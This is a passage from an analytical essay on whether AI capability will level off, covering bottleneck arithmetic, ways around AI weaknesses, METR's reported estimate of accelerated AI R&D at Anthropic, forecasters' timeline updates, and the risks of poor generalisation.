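Counting objects in crowded pictures, or judging which research ideas deserve a year's work, might stay hard for AI however much developers scale their systems. Capability would then level off only if important abilities also depended on the missing ones (premise 4). Some do not. For example, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion even though it could not have recognised a chessboard in a photograph.

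### The slow tenth

A firm needs 100 hours of work to write an environmental report. AI takes over 90 of those hours and does that part 100 times faster, while the other 10 hours, which go into judgement calls, take as long as before. The report now takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 hours, so the firm is about 9 times faster. If only one hour had resisted, the total would be 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 hours, or about 50 times faster. In general,

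speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it does that share. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI needs no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

This firm would gain very little from an AI that did the 90 hours of work faster, since even an instant one would raise the speed-up only from 9 to 10. An AI that could also do nine of the last ten hours would raise it to 50. Developers therefore have a strong reason to work on the weakness.

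In this model, a bottleneck limits how fast work gets done, but not how much can eventually be done. A laboratory that completes ten years' worth of research every year, and never gets any faster, still adds to its knowledge every year. Capability would reach a ceiling only if there were a step that neither AI nor the people working with it could complete.

The model fits work in which every step must happen, in order and in fixed proportions. A drug trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years even if the analysis takes a minute. But the company can run fifty trials at once and get fifty times as many results. People also change the proportions when one part of the work becomes much easier. An engineer who used to think hard before building her only prototype may now build a hundred in simulation and keep the best, which replaces some of the thinking.

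The model's estimate of the speed-up can also be too high. If someone at the firm has to spend five hours checking the AI's part of the report, the total rises to 15.9 hours and the speed-up falls to a factor of about 6.

### Ways round a weakness

Tools can replace a missing skill. A model that can't count the bolts in a photograph of a box can have the box weighed. If each bolt weighs 12 grams and the contents weigh 1,272 grams, it holds 106 bolts. The count will be wrong if some bolts are longer and the model doesn't notice. The model still has to perceive enough to choose the right tool and recognise a wrong result, and the coding agents on ActiveVision did not always do this.

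Another way around a weakness is to make many attempts and have a checker pick out a good one. A model that proves a theorem in 2% of its attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200, and a proof checker will identify the correct proof. The method works poorly on the hardest problems if the checker is less reliable. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. About two-thirds of the accepted answers are right when 2% of attempts are right, but only about 1% are when one attempt in 10,000 is right. The method also can't help when only one attempt is possible, as when a self-driving car approaches a closed road.

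People can make the fuzzy judgements themselves. A client who wants a "welcoming" house can choose among twenty AI-made drawings in ten minutes. But human attention is limited. If an agent needs five minutes of somebody's judgement per hour, one person can look after twelve agents. If the agents become ten times faster and need advice ten times as often, that person can look after only one.

Human help also adds little where people judge badly. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters perform well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly, mostly because they seldom get quick and clear feedback on their decisions. AI may also stay weak on the fuzzy problems this second group faces, but a weakness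 that people share can't keep AI below the human level.

Finally, somebody can restate a fuzzy task as a checkable one. "Is Saudi Arabia changing its oil policy?" has no definite answer, but "Will Saudi Arabia support production cuts in November 2014?" does. Questions like this made up the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest that Sotala describes. Its organisers used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

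(P(yes) − Y)² + (P(no) − N)²

where Y is 1 and N is 0 if the answer turns out to be yes, and the other way round if it is no. Lower scores are better. One participant put the chance of no at 80%. The Saudis did not support cuts, so that forecast scored 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Had they done so, it would have scored 1.28. Always answering 50% scores 0.5. The best participants, known as superforecasters, averaged 0.25 in the first year and 0.07 by the end of the second. A developer could use the same score as a verifiable reward.

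Restating a fuzzy question as a checkable one fails when the new question leaves out what mattered in the original. A minister may get excellent forecasts of an ally's votes and troop movements and still misjudge whether it is trustworthy. Some questions have no checkable version, such as how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

The weakness therefore matters most for tasks where all four methods fail, such as handling an unexpected diplomatic crisis within an hour. People would still have to do these tasks, but AI could keep improving at everything else.

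### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence doesn't fall on a single scale running from narrow AI through people to superintelligence. They say critics assume such a scale when they treat a silly mistake as proof that a system isn't really intelligent, as critics often do. On that scale, a system that makes a mistake no person would make must rank below people.

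They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general the wider the range of both. Since there are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, they think any single score is arbitrary. Suppose a person scores 60 on proofs and 95 on following ropes through a tangle, while a model scores 98 and 10. With equal weights, the person wins by 77.5 to 54. If proofs get nine-tenths of the weight, the model wins by 89.2 to 63.5.

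They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI combines strengths and failures in ways that people rarely see in one another. They compare AI's failures to optical illusions. Seeing two equal lines as unequal would look ridiculous to a being immune to the illusion, but nobody concludes from such mistakes that people lack general intelligence. Adversarial examples may reveal similar blind spots in image classifiers.

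A very low or very high score on one benchmark does not establish how capable a model is in general. Leading models fail almost completely on ActiveVision but may still have considerable general ability, and a model could get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without being able to run a school.

This argument is weaker against a pattern of failures. If a system fails at a hundred different tasks that require keeping track of an object, it probably can't keep track of objects, and any work that depends on this will suffer. Illusions also do people little harm partly because people built their roads, tools and signs to suit human eyes, while AI has to work in the same world with different blind spots. A single scale still has some use in practice, since Ho and colleagues could place 38 benchmarks on one.

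Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly agree with the critics. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain. But they also expect AI to far exceed people in other ways without ever going through a humanlike stage. If they are right, "capability will level off" is too vague to test until somebody specifies which abilities it covers.

### A limit on one design

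A ceiling on one architecture would cap AI capability only if nobody found a better architecture, or if nobody would pay for it. Propellers lose efficiency as the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound, which limited the speed of propeller-driven aircraft, but engineers built jets that flew faster. Cost could still stop progress. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, mainly because flying faster costs too much.

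The human brain, which Sutskever cited, is the best evidence that a better design is possible. Unless the brain does something that no machine can copy, a machine could generalise as well as people do. But the brain's example doesn't show that engineers will find such a design soon, or that it will run cheaply on computer chips.

Sotala considers how far such a machine could surpass people. Human brains face limits, such as the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of signals between neurons, that have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at the level these limits set.

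The benefits of greater ability don't seem to run out within the human range. A long-running American study followed young people whose ability put them in the top 1%. In the highest quarter of this group, 32% later earned a doctorate and 3% got tenure at a leading university, compared with 20% and 0.4% in the lowest quarter. Schooling and ambition may explain some of this difference, and a trend among people is weak evidence about ability beyond the human range.

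Critics can answer that the world itself is hard to predict. If errors in a weather forecast double every day, forecasting ten days further ahead takes measurements about a thousand times as precise (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A far more intelligent forecaster with the same instruments would soon be limited by their precision.

Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did 100 days ahead, and they probably did so without considering vastly more factors. People can typically handle only about three causes when they imagine how a situation will develop, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables. What counts as predictable also changes, as it did with weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good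 theory.

The paper makes a good case that machines could surpass the human level, but it does not show that current methods will surpass it. It predates today's language models and assumes that AI will learn accurate models of the world, which the critics doubt.

### When AI does the research

AI now does part of the research that might find a better method, if one exists. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much difference this makes. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that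 AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of this report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) In the bottleneck model, a speed-up of 1.7 means AI has taken over at least 41% of the work, even if it does its share instantly. Research isn't a fixed job, so this is only a rough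 guide, but it suggests AI is speeding up a large part of the process.

The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's methods put this milestone between February 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

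Others have reached similar conclusions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel thought this would probably take most of a decade. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR has observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

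The AI Futures Project's record is a reason for some caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model at that point gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. The forecasters acknowledged this surprise and looked for its causes, but could not firmly explain why the model had been wrong. Their forecast moved so far because of one heavily redacted report that it could move back again.

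### Is research judgement a fuzzy problem?

Sceptics accept that AI speeds up research but doubt that it speeds up the part that matters most. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run experiments on large computing clusters. He argues that this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature", and that good ideas will become more valuable than good execution.

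In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) adds that METR studied the automation of AI research, not whether it would lead to expertise in every other field. Developers may be unable to collect the data they need in those fields, and he finds it plausible that fuzzy tasks would be a bottleneck, though he hasn't looked into this closely. He also thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, part of the acceleration would end when the supply of computing power stopped growing.

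Put together, these doubts make the best case for premise 4:

1. To find a method that generalises better, somebody has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.
2. This judgement is a fuzzy problem, because it can take years to find out whether an idea was good.
3. AI is weak at fuzzy problems.
4. AI will therefore speed up every part of AI research except the part that could remove this weakness.

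Lifland and colleagues assume the opposite. One of their methods extrapolates a steady improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try. In the runs of their main model that fit METR's estimate, AI typically matched the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. But METR's main measurement covers well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about taste.

Poor research taste matters more when experiments are expensive. Suppose one in 20 of a top researcher's ideas works, but only one in 100 of an AI's. The AI then needs about 100 experiments per success instead of 20. At $1,000 each, that is $100,000 instead of $20,000, a difference a large company could easily afford. At $10 million each, it is $1 billion instead of $200 million. AI can therefore make up for poor judgement by running more experiments when they are small, but not when they are the largest training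 runs.

Some research judgement is also easier to train than step 2 suggests. Developers can often see within days whether a change to a training method lowers the loss, so they can have a model predict the results of thousands of small experiments and score its predictions. They can't score a decision to abandon a whole approach this way, and finding a new way of learning may require such a decision.

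Even if the sceptics are entirely right, people can keep making these decisions while AI carries out their experiments. In the bottleneck model, the speed of human judgement would then limit progress. Capability would grow more slowly than the AI Futures Project predicts, but it would keep growing unless people also failed to find a better method.

### What a ceiling would mean for risk

A ceiling would protect people from dangerous AI only if it lay below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. The critics' argument gives no reason to expect this. Sotala points out that AI could master fields such as software security and mathematics largely from existing material, and that those fields alone might make it capable enough to be dangerous. An attacker breaking into computers can also make many attempts and check whether each one worked, so a weakness at fuzzy problems would offer little protection.

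Companies' own warning thresholds don't require general intelligence either, so a system could cross one while still losing track of a rope in a photograph. Cotra explains that one of Anthropic's thresholds is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

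Poor generalisation is also a danger in itself. Developers train models to behave safely and then test them, but the tests can't include every situation. A model that generalises badly may pass them all and still do harm in a situation nobody thought of. If this happens once in 100,000 uses, a system used ten million times a day will do harm about 100 times a day.

These failures may also come in groups, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, while human drivers make different ones. Three Waymo cars, for example, drove into the same closed section of freeway. If AI is as strange as Chilson and Schwitzgebel think, its supervisors will also find it hard to predict where it will fail. An agent might manage an electricity grid better than any engineer for years, leading the operator to dismiss most of the engineers, and then treat a broken sensor's readings as real.
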